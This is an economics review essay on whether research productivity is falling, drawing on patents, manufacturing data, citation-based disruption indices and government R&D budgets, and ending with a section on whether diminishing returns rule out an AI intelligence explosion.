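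Fort and colleagues acknowledge that in their first link they show that more research brings more patents a year, but not that it makes a firm's stock of patents grow by a higher percentage, which the second link requires. If that percentage had kept rising, the contribution of patents to growth would have risen steadily too. They add that the percentage growth of a firm's patents almost has to slow down after its first few, so firm-level data could never show it rising indefinitely. The growth rate of the country's total stock of patents did increase.

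That last point limits this reply. Suppose the national stock of patents doubled while patents per research dollar rose 1.5-fold. The stock's percentage growth per research dollar would then have fallen by only a quarter, far less than research productivity has fallen on Bloom and colleagues' measure. So anyone who treats a patent as a constant unit of ideas has to conclude that most of the decline happened after the invention. Believers in depletion have a stronger argument if they deny that a patent is a constant unit, and the legal changes and the falling market value of patents both support that denial.

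They can also point to ideas that nobody patents. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that these may matter more for growth than patented ideas and may have become harder to find. Better ways to run a warehouse or organise a hospital would raise growth without appearing in patent counts, so a shortage of them would show up as a fall in the growth not associated with patents.

### How widely manufacturing has slowed

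Depletion and the competing explanations imply slowdowns in different firms. If the best firms keep advancing but others have stopped learning from them, the followers should slow down. If dominant companies are squeezing out small ones, the small firms should slow down. If ideas have become harder to find in general, nearly all firms should slow down, perhaps most of all in research-dependent firms and industries.

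Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, tested these predictions in American manufacturing. Output per hour there grew by about 3.5% a year between 1987 and 2007 and hardly at all between 2010 and 2022, while TFP growth fell from about 1.3% to near zero. They separated the four industries that had grown fastest before 2007, including computers and electronics, from the rest. Within each narrowly defined industry, they called the largest 10% of listed firms leaders and the others followers.

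Productivity growth slowed for both leaders and followers in both groups of industries, whether Lashkari and Pearce measured size by employment or by revenue. The less dynamic industries accounted for about 70% of the slowdown in output per hour. Leaders in the fast-growing industries accounted for about a quarter of it, but for nearly half of the slowdown in TFP. *The Stylized Facts of the United States Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* reports that the slowdown was broad but a few industries accounted for most of it.

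The results differ when Lashkari and Pearce define leaders as the most productive firms. These firms slowed down much less, and in the less dynamic industries their TFP growth accelerated. Followers then account for 88% of the slowdown in output per hour. Lashkari and Pearce give this result little weight because the most productive firms are often small. It also calls for caution because firms move in and out of this group quickly, so the group partly consists of firms that happened to have a few good years. Still, the result is a problem for depletion, since firms at the frontier should be the first to run out of ideas while followers still have plenty to copy. Lashkari and Pearce also say that it does not fit the explanation that the most productive firms have run out of ideas.

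They also estimated how strongly an industry's research affects its productivity over the following four years. The elasticity was a third to a half lower for 1987–2022 than for 1987–2006. Since the longer period includes the shorter one, the effect must have been weaker still in the later years, but there were too few of those years to estimate it separately. The decline persists when they remove shocks that affected all industries, such as the aftermath of the financial crisis, but in data on single firms, removing such shocks eliminates much of it.

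The rising elasticity that Ando and colleagues found in manufacturing does not necessarily contradict this, because their comparison of firms within an industry leaves out what firms lose to rivals. An estimate for a whole industry includes those losses and whatever firms learn from each other. Lashkari and Pearce suggest that faster obsolescence or weaker learning between firms could reconcile the two results.

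Gradual depletion is also unlikely to be the only cause of the slowdown, because TFP growth stopped almost completely within a few years of 2007. If research productivity falls by about 5% a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, a constant research effort that raised TFP by 1.3% a year in the late 1990s would still raise it by about 0.5% a year in the mid-2010s. Research effort grew over that period, which should have kept TFP growth higher.

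Faulty measurement may explain part of this. In *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025) estimate that official statistics miss many quality improvements and so understate TFP growth by 1.7 percentage points a year in durable goods, such as machinery and electronics, and by 0.4 points in other manufacturing. With that correction, manufacturing TFP kept growing after 2007. But the error was at least as large before the slowdown, so correcting it raises growth in both periods without removing the slowdown.

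### Research in the wrong firms

Research could also achieve less because it takes place in the wrong firms or aims at the wrong goals. Ufuk Akcigit, an economist at the University of Chicago, has studied this with Nathan Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors. In an article for the IMF, Akcigit reports that the share of American inventors working for companies more than 20 years old with over 1,000 employees rose from about 48% in 2000 to 58% by 2015.

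Higher pay seems to have attracted inventors to established firms, whose pay advantage over young firms widened by 20% after 2000. But inventors who joined established firms became 6% less innovative than those who joined young ones. Akcigit suggests that some large companies hire inventors to keep them away from competitors, then give them work that makes little use of their skills. He calls this "innovation-stifling hiring" and reports that firms claiming tax credits for research are more likely to do it. He and other colleagues also found that as Italian firms rise into the top 20 of their industry, they hire more local politicians and produce fewer patents.

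The direct loss from these moves is small. If an extra 10% of inventors work for established firms and each is 6% less innovative as a result, the country loses about 0.6% of its innovation. Even if every inventor had moved from a young firm to an old one, the loss would be only 6%. The theory can explain a large part of the slowdown only if the lost ideas were unusually valuable, or if hiring away a start-up's best people often kept it from becoming a serious competitor, which may happen but would not show up in the 6% figure.

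Some of the shift may also have occurred without inventors changing employers. Qualcomm, founded in 1985, counted as a young firm in 2000 and an established one in 2015, so inventors who stayed there moved from one category to the other. In Fort and colleagues' data, firms with more than 10,000 employees received about 49% of patents in the 1990s and 48% in the 2010s. These firms are not the same group as the established firms, but their share shows little sign of invention becoming concentrated in the largest companies.

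Other research supports the broader claim that firms allocate research badly. Research spending is well allocated when the last dollar achieves as much in one firm as in another. Lehr, using the patents and accounts of listed American firms, concludes that the allocation has become less efficient. Gordon and Ryu (2026), in *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Mysterious Disappearance of Productivity Growth*, argue that manufacturers have moved their research from basic science and better processes to refining products and extending brands. They list this shift alongside diminishing returns and a decline in public research, so they treat misallocation and depletion as working together.

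Without any depletion, misallocation would have to be extraordinarily bad to explain the whole 8-fold fall in national research productivity since the 1960s. The average research dollar would have to be only an eighth as effective as it would be if firms still allocated research as well as they did then. If misallocation wasted a third of what research could achieve, which would be a very large loss, other causes would still have to explain a fall of more than 5-fold.

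## Evidence from scientific papers and scientists' careers

Patents and company accounts miss most basic science, because universities publish their discoveries instead of selling them. Scientific papers record this work, and databases list tens of millions of them, many from before 1950, with their dates, authors and references. But a discovery in a journal has no price, so economists cannot total the value of papers as they total sales.

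The number of papers published is a poor measure of scientific progress. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) cites an estimate that scientific output has grown by about 5% a year since 1945, doubling every 14 years. But scientists whose careers depend on long publication lists can split one result among several papers, so this growth may reflect little additional progress. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli et al., 2026) notes that papers per researcher have risen sharply while measures of novelty and breakthroughs have not. Most studies therefore look at how scientists train, work and cite one another.

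### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University set out the best-known argument of this kind in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008; final version 2009). People can hand over machines directly, but each person has to learn existing knowledge from scratch. As knowledge accumulates, each generation therefore has more to learn before it can add anything. Researchers can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower field and relying on colleagues for the rest.

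Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how.

Jones looked for larger teams and greater specialisation in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose 35%, from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 of his technical categories. He measured specialisation by how often solo inventors changed field between patents, since a narrow expert finds it harder to move. Such changes became about 6% less common each decade.

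Patents don't give inventors' ages, so Jones looked up birth dates on a public website and found them for about 55,000 people. Among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. This result is less secure than the others because the sample was not random and the trend disappeared among people who first patented after 35.

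Jones also compared fields and found that drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average and patents for amusement devices had 1.41, yet inventors in nearly every field obtained their first patent at about age 29. He explains this by career choice. If drug research took ten more years of study than designing amusement devices for the same reward, few people would choose drug research. Inventors in fields with more to learn therefore specialize more narrowly and work in larger teams, rather than starting later.

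The patterns fit the theory, but the measured changes are small compared with the fall in research productivity. At 0.66 years per decade, the delay grows by about 3.3 years in half a century, less than a tenth of a 36-year career. If a team of 2.33 people in 1999 achieved only as much as a team of 1.73 had in 1975, output per inventor would have fallen by 26%, or about 1.2% a year, compared with about 5% a year for national research productivity. Narrower expertise may also do harm not captured in these figures, for example if researchers overlook useful connections between fields.

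The loss may be greater among the most gifted people. In *Age and Great Invention* (2008), Jones found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors now achieve much less when young than their predecessors did a century ago, and don't make up for it after middle age. The pattern closely follows the age at which they finish their doctorates.

The burden of knowledge is part of β, and Jones says it affects growth in much the same way as depletion. National figures can't separate the two, but the remedies differ. Better teaching and tools that let researchers use knowledge they haven't mastered would lighten the burden, but neither would bring back easy discoveries that have already been made.

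### How the disruption index works

Citations offer a way to study the discoveries themselves. If a discovery makes earlier work obsolete, later scientists should cite the discovery and stop citing what came before. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith turned this idea into an index in 2017:

disruption = (papers citing only the new work − papers citing it and its references) / (all papers citing the new work, its references or both)

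Suppose a paper describes a new alloy. Over the next five years, six papers cite the alloy paper but none of its references, two cite both the alloy paper and at least one of its references, and two cite only its references. The index is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. It would be 1 if all ten cited the alloy paper but none of its references, and −1 if all ten cited the alloy paper and at least one of its references.

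James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, since it replaced earlier models such as Linus Pauling's triple helix. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, because it built on theorems that researchers continued to use. Both papers contributed to Nobel Prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a discovery is unimportant.

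*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) made the index famous by applying it to about 25 million papers and 3.9 million US patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. For patents in computing and communications, it fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010. Most of the decline came early, and patent scores seemed to level off after 2000.

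Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" also became rarer in paper titles, while "improve" and "enhance" became more common. Park and colleagues found that the ratio of distinct words to total words in titles fell too, but it tends to fall anyway as the number of titles grows.

The number of highly disruptive papers stayed nearly constant. If a field publishes 1,000 papers one year and 10,000 a few decades later, and 50 are highly disruptive each time, their share falls from 5% to 0.5% even though the field makes as many breakthroughs as before. Similarly, in the national accounts, growth stayed roughly steady while research effort multiplied. Science achieved less per paper and per scientist, but not necessarily less in total.

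### The dispute over missing references

The index is misleading when a database contains no references for a paper. The database then cannot show later papers citing those references, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues found 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 in the 2023 study. A software bug had dropped them from the published histograms, but the averages still included them. Without them, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank considerably for patents.

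In a similar open database, 97% of the papers that scored 1 had no recorded references. When Holst and colleagues opened 100 of these papers, they found that 93 cited earlier work. They concluded that the falling average mostly reflects better record-keeping. For example, if the share of papers without recorded references fell from 35% to 5%, and all other papers scored zero, the average would fall by 0.30 with no change in science.

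Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that their critics' database was much worse than their own, with about three times as many papers without references. The critics' database included at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries, letters and similar items, and 456 *For Dummies* guides. The database behind the 2023 study contained 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had opened. It had references for 45 of them, and the study had excluded the other three. The check therefore reveals little about errors in the original data.

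Park and colleagues then repeated their analysis with a separate adjustment for papers without references. The index still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They point out that 0.082 is about the difference in the index between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

But 0.082 is less than a quarter of the unadjusted fall in the physical sciences and about a sixth of the unadjusted fall in the social sciences, so most of the headline decline in papers disappears. Missing references may not explain all of the difference, because the calculation also adjusts for other changes in citation practice. For patents, about half of the decline remains. The index is also poor at identifying great work. The average Nobel-winning paper scores only 0.13, far below an obscure note whose references are missing.

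Another problem is that longer reference lists can lower the index. If the alloy paper had cited one more work, a famous one cited by 90 other papers, its index would be 0.04 instead of 0.4, although the alloy would be no less original. Alexander Petersen and colleagues reproduced the historical decline in a simulation of such "citation inflation". In later work on papers from 1995 to 2015, they found almost no trend after adjusting for it, though that period begins after the steepest part of the decline. *Citations Are Late* (2026), a paper on detecting scientific change from texts, calls the index's sensitivity to reference counts and database coverage "settled background".

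### What 105 studies add

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, published by Wu, Wu and colleagues in February 2026, lists 105 studies, a large majority of which report a decline. Three of its five authors wrote the 2023 paper. The list had not passed peer review by September, according to Sobkowicz. The team found the studies mainly by searching for works that cite any of four prominent papers on disruption. Many of the studies use the same databases and versions of the same index, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared flaw.

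Studies that don't use citations are more informative. One compared the wording of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others looked at how closely new cars or mobile phones resemble earlier models, and also found a decline. (The inventory also includes a study of Japanese woodblock prints, which has little bearing on research productivity.)

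Some fields have become more disruptive, including fetal surgery and, since 2014, AI papers, though AI patents have become less disruptive. Wu and colleagues argue that a purely mechanical fault in the measurement would affect every field alike. This is reasonable, but citation habits and database coverage also change faster in some fields than in others.

*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) re-examines data from a study in *Science* by Cui and colleagues, which found that scientists become less likely to publish disruptive papers as they age. In the same data, Iraq and Nigeria rank as the most disruptive countries, with more than half of their papers scoring positive, compared with 27% in China. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in small or poorly funded research systems cite local work instead of international work, which would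 raise the score without any breakthrough. The finding about age may likewise show only that younger scientists cite differently.

*Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) finds that gaps in the data distort comparisons between countries for patents too. A trend within one country could still be real, but citation habits vary over time as well as between countries. These studies make some decline in disruption likely, especially for patents, but the famous falls of 90% or more greatly overstate it.

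### Crowding in large fields

Progress may also slow because too many people work on the same subject at once. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers each year, the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers changed less over time.

They attribute this to a shortage of attention. Nobody can read tens of thousands of new papers a year, so readers fall back on well-known works. Authors then struggle to get a paper published, read or cited unless it refers to those works. Few new papers become highly cited, and those few don't get there by gradually gaining attention.

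Fields also tend to grow as they age, which makes the cause hard to establish. A young field may try many directions, settle on a productive set of ideas and then attract more researchers because of them. Age would then explain both its size and its stable list of famous papers. Chu and Evans accept that they cannot rule this out. The list may also be stable because the papers' ideas are correct and still useful.

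If size is the cause, the problem is crowding, which lowers λ, rather than depletion, which raises β. In *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to show how crowding could be a problem even if discoveries never became harder. In the model, each researcher has a level of knowledge and acts about once per unit of time, either raising their own level by one step or copying the level of someone further ahead.

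In one version, everyone knows who is furthest ahead, and only those people innovate while the rest catch up. With N researchers, knowledge then advances at a speed of about √(2N/π). A community of 100 advances by about 8 steps per unit of time and a community of 10,000 by about 80, so a hundred times as many people achieve only ten times the speed. Each advance takes one act of innovation, so innovation makes up about 8% of activity in the smaller community and 0.8% in the larger one.

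In the other version, researchers don't know who is ahead and copy colleagues at random. Progress then has a maximum speed, no matter how many people join. As the community grows, researchers must also spend a larger share of their time absorbing other people's results to progress as fast as possible.

The first version corresponds to a λ of 0.5, which makes crowding too weak to explain the American record. A 23-fold rise in research effort would have made growth almost five times as fast, but growth slowed. The model also assumes that everyone works on a single line of research. A hundred separate fields of 100 people each would make 800 steps in total, compared with 80 for one field of 10,000. Crowding may therefore depend less on how many scientists there are than on whether they spread into new subjects.

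### Asking scientists to compare discoveries

Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen tried a more direct method in *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, a 2018 essay in the *Atlantic*. They showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. Physicists rated discoveries from the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum mechanics emerged, above those of any later decade. In chemistry and medicine, later discoveries did about as well as earlier ones or slightly better. Because far more people and money went into science later in the century, Collison and Nielsen concluded that each dollar and researcher now achieves much less.

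The survey avoids the faults of citation data but has others. Nobel committees award a few prizes a year however much science produces. If the number of great discoveries had risen tenfold, most would not have won a prize, so the survey would have missed them. The winners should then have been better on average, because committees would have had more to choose from, but committees may choose badly. The survey may also favor older discoveries, because scientists learn them as students and have seen more of their consequences. The comparison stops with work from the 1980s because too few later discoveries had won prizes, and it leaves out fields without a Nobel Prize, such as computer science.

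Comparing discoveries in pairs also gives only their order of importance. A physicist who ranks the neutron above a later particle has not said whether it matters twice as much or ten times as much, so the survey can't measure how fast research productivity fell.

### Depletion, learning or measurement

Park and colleagues doubt that depletion explains the fall in disruption, because disruption fell at similar rates in very different fields, which are unlikely to have run out of easy discoveries at the same time. But better record-keeping and longer reference lists across all of science would also produce similar declines. The similarity is therefore evidence against depletion only if the decline is real. If the decline is mostly an artefact, there is less for depletion to explain.

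The evidence that researchers have more to learn than they used to is stronger because it doesn't depend on the disruption index. Even among patents from the same period, teams are larger and inventors more specialised in areas with more earlier work, so changes in record-keeping over time can't explain the pattern. But an old field may have both more to learn and fewer easy discoveries left, and researchers could respond to either by forming larger teams. Young fields are equally ambiguous, since newcomers to fetal surgery, for example, had both little to read and plenty left to discover.

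A combination of causes seems most likely. Learning costs have risen, but on Jones's figures their direct effect is too small to explain most of the national decline, and much of the fall in disruption comes from the way the index works. Depletion could account for a large part of what remains, although the publication data do not measure it directly. These data also cannot be used to estimate β, since the average disruption score in the physical sciences fell by 100% even though physicists went on making discoveries.

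## Evidence from changes in government research budgets

Most of the evidence so far doesn't show whether research causes growth or growth pays for research. Governments may also spend more on research in a recession to create jobs. But some budget changes have little to do with the economy. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the United States created NASA and funded it heavily. If productivity tends to rise after changes like that, the research is much more likely to be the cause.

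Studies of this kind estimate the social return to research, because they measure the productivity of the whole economy or of firms that did not do the research.

### What followed when Congress changed the budgets

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) applied this idea to American federal budgets from 1947 to 2019. They covered the departments of defence and energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, which account for about 90% of federal research spending. They found 257 occasions when an agency's research funding rose by at least 5% in a year or fell by at least 2.5%, after inflation, and read budget documents, speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why. They set aside 46 changes that responded to short-run economic conditions, such as the 2009 stimulus. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as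 reaching the moon or curing cancer.

They date each change from when the funding took effect, because agencies may take years to spend the money and businesses can anticipate the spending. They then estimate how productivity over the next 15 years differed from what they would have predicted from earlier productivity, research, share prices and other conditions.

The results are for a budget increase large enough to raise government research capital (accumulated research spending, less depreciation) by 1%. When the money went to non-defence research, business-sector TFP hardly changed for several years and then rose slowly. The effect was clearest 8 to 15 years after the increase, and by year 15 TFP was about 0.2% higher.

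Other measures rose in a plausible order. The number of researchers rose by up to 0.5% after three to eight years, and the number of new doctorates in science and engineering rose by more than 1% after about ten years. An index of patents weighted by their stock-market value began to rise before TFP did.

Some of the 0.2% is indirect, because state and local governments also built more schools, roads and water systems after these budget increases. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtract the estimated effect of that construction and put the direct effect of 1% more research capital at about 0.11%. Government research capital averages about 6% of GDP, so the return is roughly

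0.11 / 0.06 = 1.8

An extra dollar of accumulated research adds about $1.80 to GDP each year, a return of 180%. Estimates range from 140% to 210%, depending on the method. The 2023 version of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave a wider range of 150% to 300%.

The estimates hardly change when Fieldhouse and Mertens include the 46 changes they had set aside, so any mistakes they made in judging why Congress acted probably had little effect. A harder problem is that Congress may spend more on a field when the field looks ready for a breakthrough. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that Sputnik showed Americans both that they were behind and that space technology worked. Fieldhouse and Mertens adjust for the share prices of high-technology, manufacturing and health companies, which should reflect expected breakthroughs. But the scientists advising Congress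 may have foreseen breakthroughs that investors did not.

The study also covers only one country over 74 years, and its precision depends heavily on the space race. The result is only marginally significant without the late 1950s and early 1960s. Excluding NASA's budgets gives a similar estimate but a much wider margin of error.

### Defence research

Fieldhouse and Mertens found no reliable long-run effect of defence research on productivity. Their estimates of the direct effect range from −0.13% to 0.20%, all with very wide margins of error, so the effect could be substantial or zero.

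There are good reasons to expect military research to have a smaller effect than non-defence research. It is often secret, which keeps other firms from building on it, and more of the money goes into developing particular weapons. Up to 66 cents of each extra dollar in defence budgets went to development, while up to 32 cents of each extra dollar in non-defence budgets went to basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a particular product in mind. Defence research might also take longer than 15 years to reach civilian industry, in which case the study would miss its benefits.

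*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) studied defence research in individual industries across many rich countries and found a larger benefit. According to Clancy, it estimates that a lasting 1% increase in an industry's defence research raises its productivity growth by 0.08%. Clancy notes that countries that spend more on defence research also tend to spend more on other research, so the estimate may include some of the effect of that other research.

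### Public and private research

In *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (2024), Arnaud Dyèvre, then at the London School of Economics, looked for the same benefits in individual firms. Firms allow more comparisons than the American economy as a whole, because thousands of them differ in how much they can learn from a given government programme. Dyèvre used patents to match firms with agencies. If the energy department holds many patents on solar panels, an increase in its budget should help a solar company more than a drug company.

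Dyèvre also uses chance differences in who examines a patent application to compare what firms gain from publicly and privately funded inventions. Some examiners are more lenient than others, and inventors cannot choose their examiner, so other firms are more likely to learn of an invention if its application happens to reach a lenient one.

In a June 2024 draft, Dyèvre estimates that a 1% fall in the public research relevant to a firm lowers the firm's TFP growth by 0.03 to 0.08%. Dyèvre's January 2024 draft put the fall in productivity growth at 0.17%, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Both drafts cover 1950 to 2020. Dyèvre also concludes that other firms gain at least twice as much from public research as from private research, and that small firms lose most when public research declines.

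Growth may have slowed partly because the United States shifted away from government research towards a less productive kind. Government research grew much more slowly after the 1960s, and Dyèvre attributes about a third of the slowdown in American TFP growth to its decline. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute between a fifth and a quarter of the slowdown between 1947–69 and 1970–89 to slower growth of government research.

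The shift from public to private research cannot explain most of the fall in research productivity, however. Suppose that public research is three times as productive as private research. Even if the United States had moved from only public research in the 1960s to only private research in the 2000s, a far larger shift than actually occurred, research productivity would have fallen 3-fold, whereas Bloom and colleagues measured an 8-fold fall.

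### The budget office's estimate

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, has used some of this work to forecast the effects of future budgets. *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) considers an extra $30 billion a year for non-defence research over ten years, an increase of about a third. It adds up the extra GDP over 30 years, discounts it at 7% a year, and divides by the federal money spent.

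They calculate the return in two ways. The first treats research as capital, as Fieldhouse and Mertens do, and gives $5.15 of GDP per federal dollar if the government borrows the money. The second gives $1.98. Because about 54% of the money pays for labour, it estimates how many researchers the funding would add or train and what those people would contribute over their careers. If the government cuts other spending instead of borrowing, the figures are $5.41 and $2.24. Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (2026) quotes combined figures of $3.57 and $3.82, which are the averages of the two methods.

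Research looks worthwhile under either method, but the estimated benefit is more than twice as large under the first as under the second. The CBO figures also do not independently confirm the earlier study, since Campbell and colleagues say they rely heavily on its estimates.

Their most original contribution is an estimate of how fast knowledge depreciates. The usual rate of 16% a year is meant to describe how fast a firm's research loses its commercial value. But other people can still use the knowledge behind a product after a rival overtakes it. Campbell and colleagues therefore estimate how quickly later inventors stop citing old patents. They get rates between 4% and 12% and use 7%. Citations are an imperfect guide to usefulness, but it is important to distinguish research's commercial value from its usefulness to others. The rise in obsolescence that Ando and colleagues found in manufacturing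 could greatly shorten the life of a firm's research without shortening its life for society in the same proportion.

### The average return on all research

Benjamin Jones and the economist Lawrence Summers estimated the social return without studying any particular budget. They assume that research causes all growth in income per person, which has averaged about 1.8% a year in the United States since the 1950s. Suppose the country spends 2.7% of GDP on research. If it stopped for one year, it would save 2.7% of GDP once, but output would be 1.8% lower in every later year. The return is therefore

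1.8% / 2.7% = 67% a year

The result depends on how much of growth is attributed to research. If research caused only two thirds of growth, the return would be 45%. The result is also an average, and an extra dollar achieves less than the average dollar if researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.75, the return on the extra dollar would start at about 50%.

Jones and Summers's 67% is the return on all research, while Fieldhouse and Mertens' 140 to 210% is the return on government research outside defence. Clancy (2025), in *May 2025 Updates*, shows how both could be right. About 54% of American research since the Second World War has been private, 26% defence and 20% other government research. Clancy assumes returns of 55% for private research, from an earlier study of American firms, 25% for defence and 175% for the rest. The weighted average is 71%, close to Jones and Summers's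 figure. The estimates are therefore compatible, but this is only weak evidence for any of them, because the defence return is little more than a guess.

### Whether the social return has fallen

None of these estimates tests whether the social return has fallen over time. Fieldhouse and Mertens report averages for the whole postwar period. One of their two methods assumes that the percentage effect of 1% more research capital stayed constant, and the other assumes that the return itself did. They check their results by leaving out one year or five years at a time, but they do not estimate early and late decades separately. They leave "whether comparable returns should be expected today" to later research.

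The estimated contribution of government research to TFP growth fell from about 0.48 percentage points a year in 1947–69 to 0.19 points in 2010–21. This isn't evidence that research became less effective, because the calculation assumes constant effectiveness. The contribution fell only because research capital grew more slowly.

Campbell and colleagues also use a past average to forecast growth up to 2056. If the return has fallen since the space race, their forecast is too high.

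A good test of whether returns have fallen would be difficult. The effects of a budget change take up to 15 years to appear, and the productivity data end in 2021, so they do not capture the full effect of changes after 2006. Even the estimate for the whole period is imprecise without the largest changes, which happened around 1960. An estimate for recent decades alone would probably be too imprecise to rule out either a large fall in returns or no fall.

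Jones and Summers's formula can be applied to separate periods. On Fieldhouse and Mertens's figures, business-sector TFP grew by 1.98% a year in 1947–69 and by 0.87% a year in 2010–21. If research had cost 2.5% of GDP in both periods, the average return would have fallen from 79% to 35%. But this calculation attributes the entire slowdown to research, including any part caused by the financial crisis or by worse use of labour and capital.

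The review of farm research that Alston and Pardey cite did consider the trend, and concluded that returns were as high as ever. But farming may not be typical, so the trend in the social return to research as a whole is unknown.

### How the return can stay high

The social return to research can stay high and steady even as research productivity falls, because the same percentage gain is worth more in a larger economy. Suppose the return starts at 100%, then GDP quadruples while researchers' pay doubles. If research productivity falls by two thirds over that time, the return is still 67%. Productivity would have to fall 16-fold for the return to drop to 12.4%, CBO's estimate of the return on roads and other public infrastructure.

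Depletion also reduces the social return by making the benefit of extra research fade. If extra research puts technology ahead of its previous path, later researchers face harder problems and the lead shrinks. In the idea production function, the lead shrinks each year by β times the growth rate of technology. With Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.4 and growth of 1.5%, that is about 5% a year, so half the lead disappears in about 14 years.

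If a dollar of research adds 67 cents a year to output forever, that gain is worth about $9.60 today at CBO's discount rate of 7%. If the gain shrinks by 5% a year, as it would with depletion as strong as Bloom and colleagues estimate, it is worth about $5.60. That is about 40% less, but still several times what the research costs.

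## Whether diminishing returns rule out an intelligence explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good, gives the classic argument for an intelligence explosion. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good thought people would more likely than not build the first such machine before 2000. Vernor Vinge quotes this prediction in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*.

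The argument shows that the improvement could repeat, but not how large each step would be. If one machine is 10% better than its designers, the next 5% better than that, the next 2.5%, and so on, the gains level off at about 21% above the original designers. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore allows that self-improvement could explode, only multiply the speed of progress, or fizzle out.

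### The objection from depletion

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks a fizzle is much more likely than an explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and warier. He cites as a prime example the 18-fold fall in research productivity in computer chips, the technology AI runs on.

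One reply is that AI systems may be better researchers than people, because they can copy knowledge from one machine to another, while every human has to learn it from scratch. Thorstad accepts that this would help a little, but says that depletion is a feature "of problems, not agents". Benjamin Jones's data on inventors also suggest that the benefit would be small. Even if the growth of research teams reflects a pure loss of output per inventor, removing that loss would lower β for the whole economy only from 3.4 to about 2.6.

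Thorstad also stresses how long the growth would have to last. Proponents of an intelligence explosion usually envision a machine hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than a person. Reaching that point would take many rounds of improvement, and even a mild fall in research productivity would become very large when compounded over them. The philosopher David Chalmers assumes that a 10% more intelligent designer can always build a system at least 10% more intelligent, and supports this by comparing what Turing designed with what an average person would have designed. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

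François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the Keras programming library, makes the stronger claim in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that science has advanced linearly even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Physicists did not understand their subject 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, he says, and they may have made slightly less progress in those fifty years than in the fifty before. Computers became about a million times faster after 1960, yet the stock of good algorithms became only a few times larger. On this view, each discovery multiplies the effort needed for the next. A self-improving AI would then stagnate unless it kept getting exponentially more computing power, and even then it might progress only linearly.

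Chollet supports this with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random value and requires a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort each and take the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that this effort allows. On average, the first achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this decline exponential, but if it were, the third researcher would have achieved only about 120.

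Total impact instead grows roughly with the square root of total effort. Two researchers together achieve 1.39 times as much as one, and three achieve 1.69 times as much. A short calculation shows that this pattern should roughly hold until the researchers have spent about a third of the effort needed to exhaust the field. Until then, exponentially growing effort produces impact that grows exponentially at half the rate. So the simulation shows depletion, equivalent to a β of 2, but it doesn't produce the straight line that Chollet wanted to explain. His AI stagnates because he assumes that difficulty rises exponentially and that the field is finite.

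Chollet offered the model as a rough sketch and later added a note citing Collison and Nielsen's survey of Nobel-winning discoveries as support. However, a ranking of discoveries cannot show whether progress is linear.

### The condition for acceleration

Growth can accelerate even as research productivity falls, if research capacity rises fast enough. In the modern economies that Bloom and colleagues studied, better technology did not automatically create more researchers. Governments and companies had to hire them. If AI systems do the research, better technology can itself increase research capacity, because improved systems are more capable and the same computers can run more of them.

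The idea production function shows what this changes. It was

growth of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

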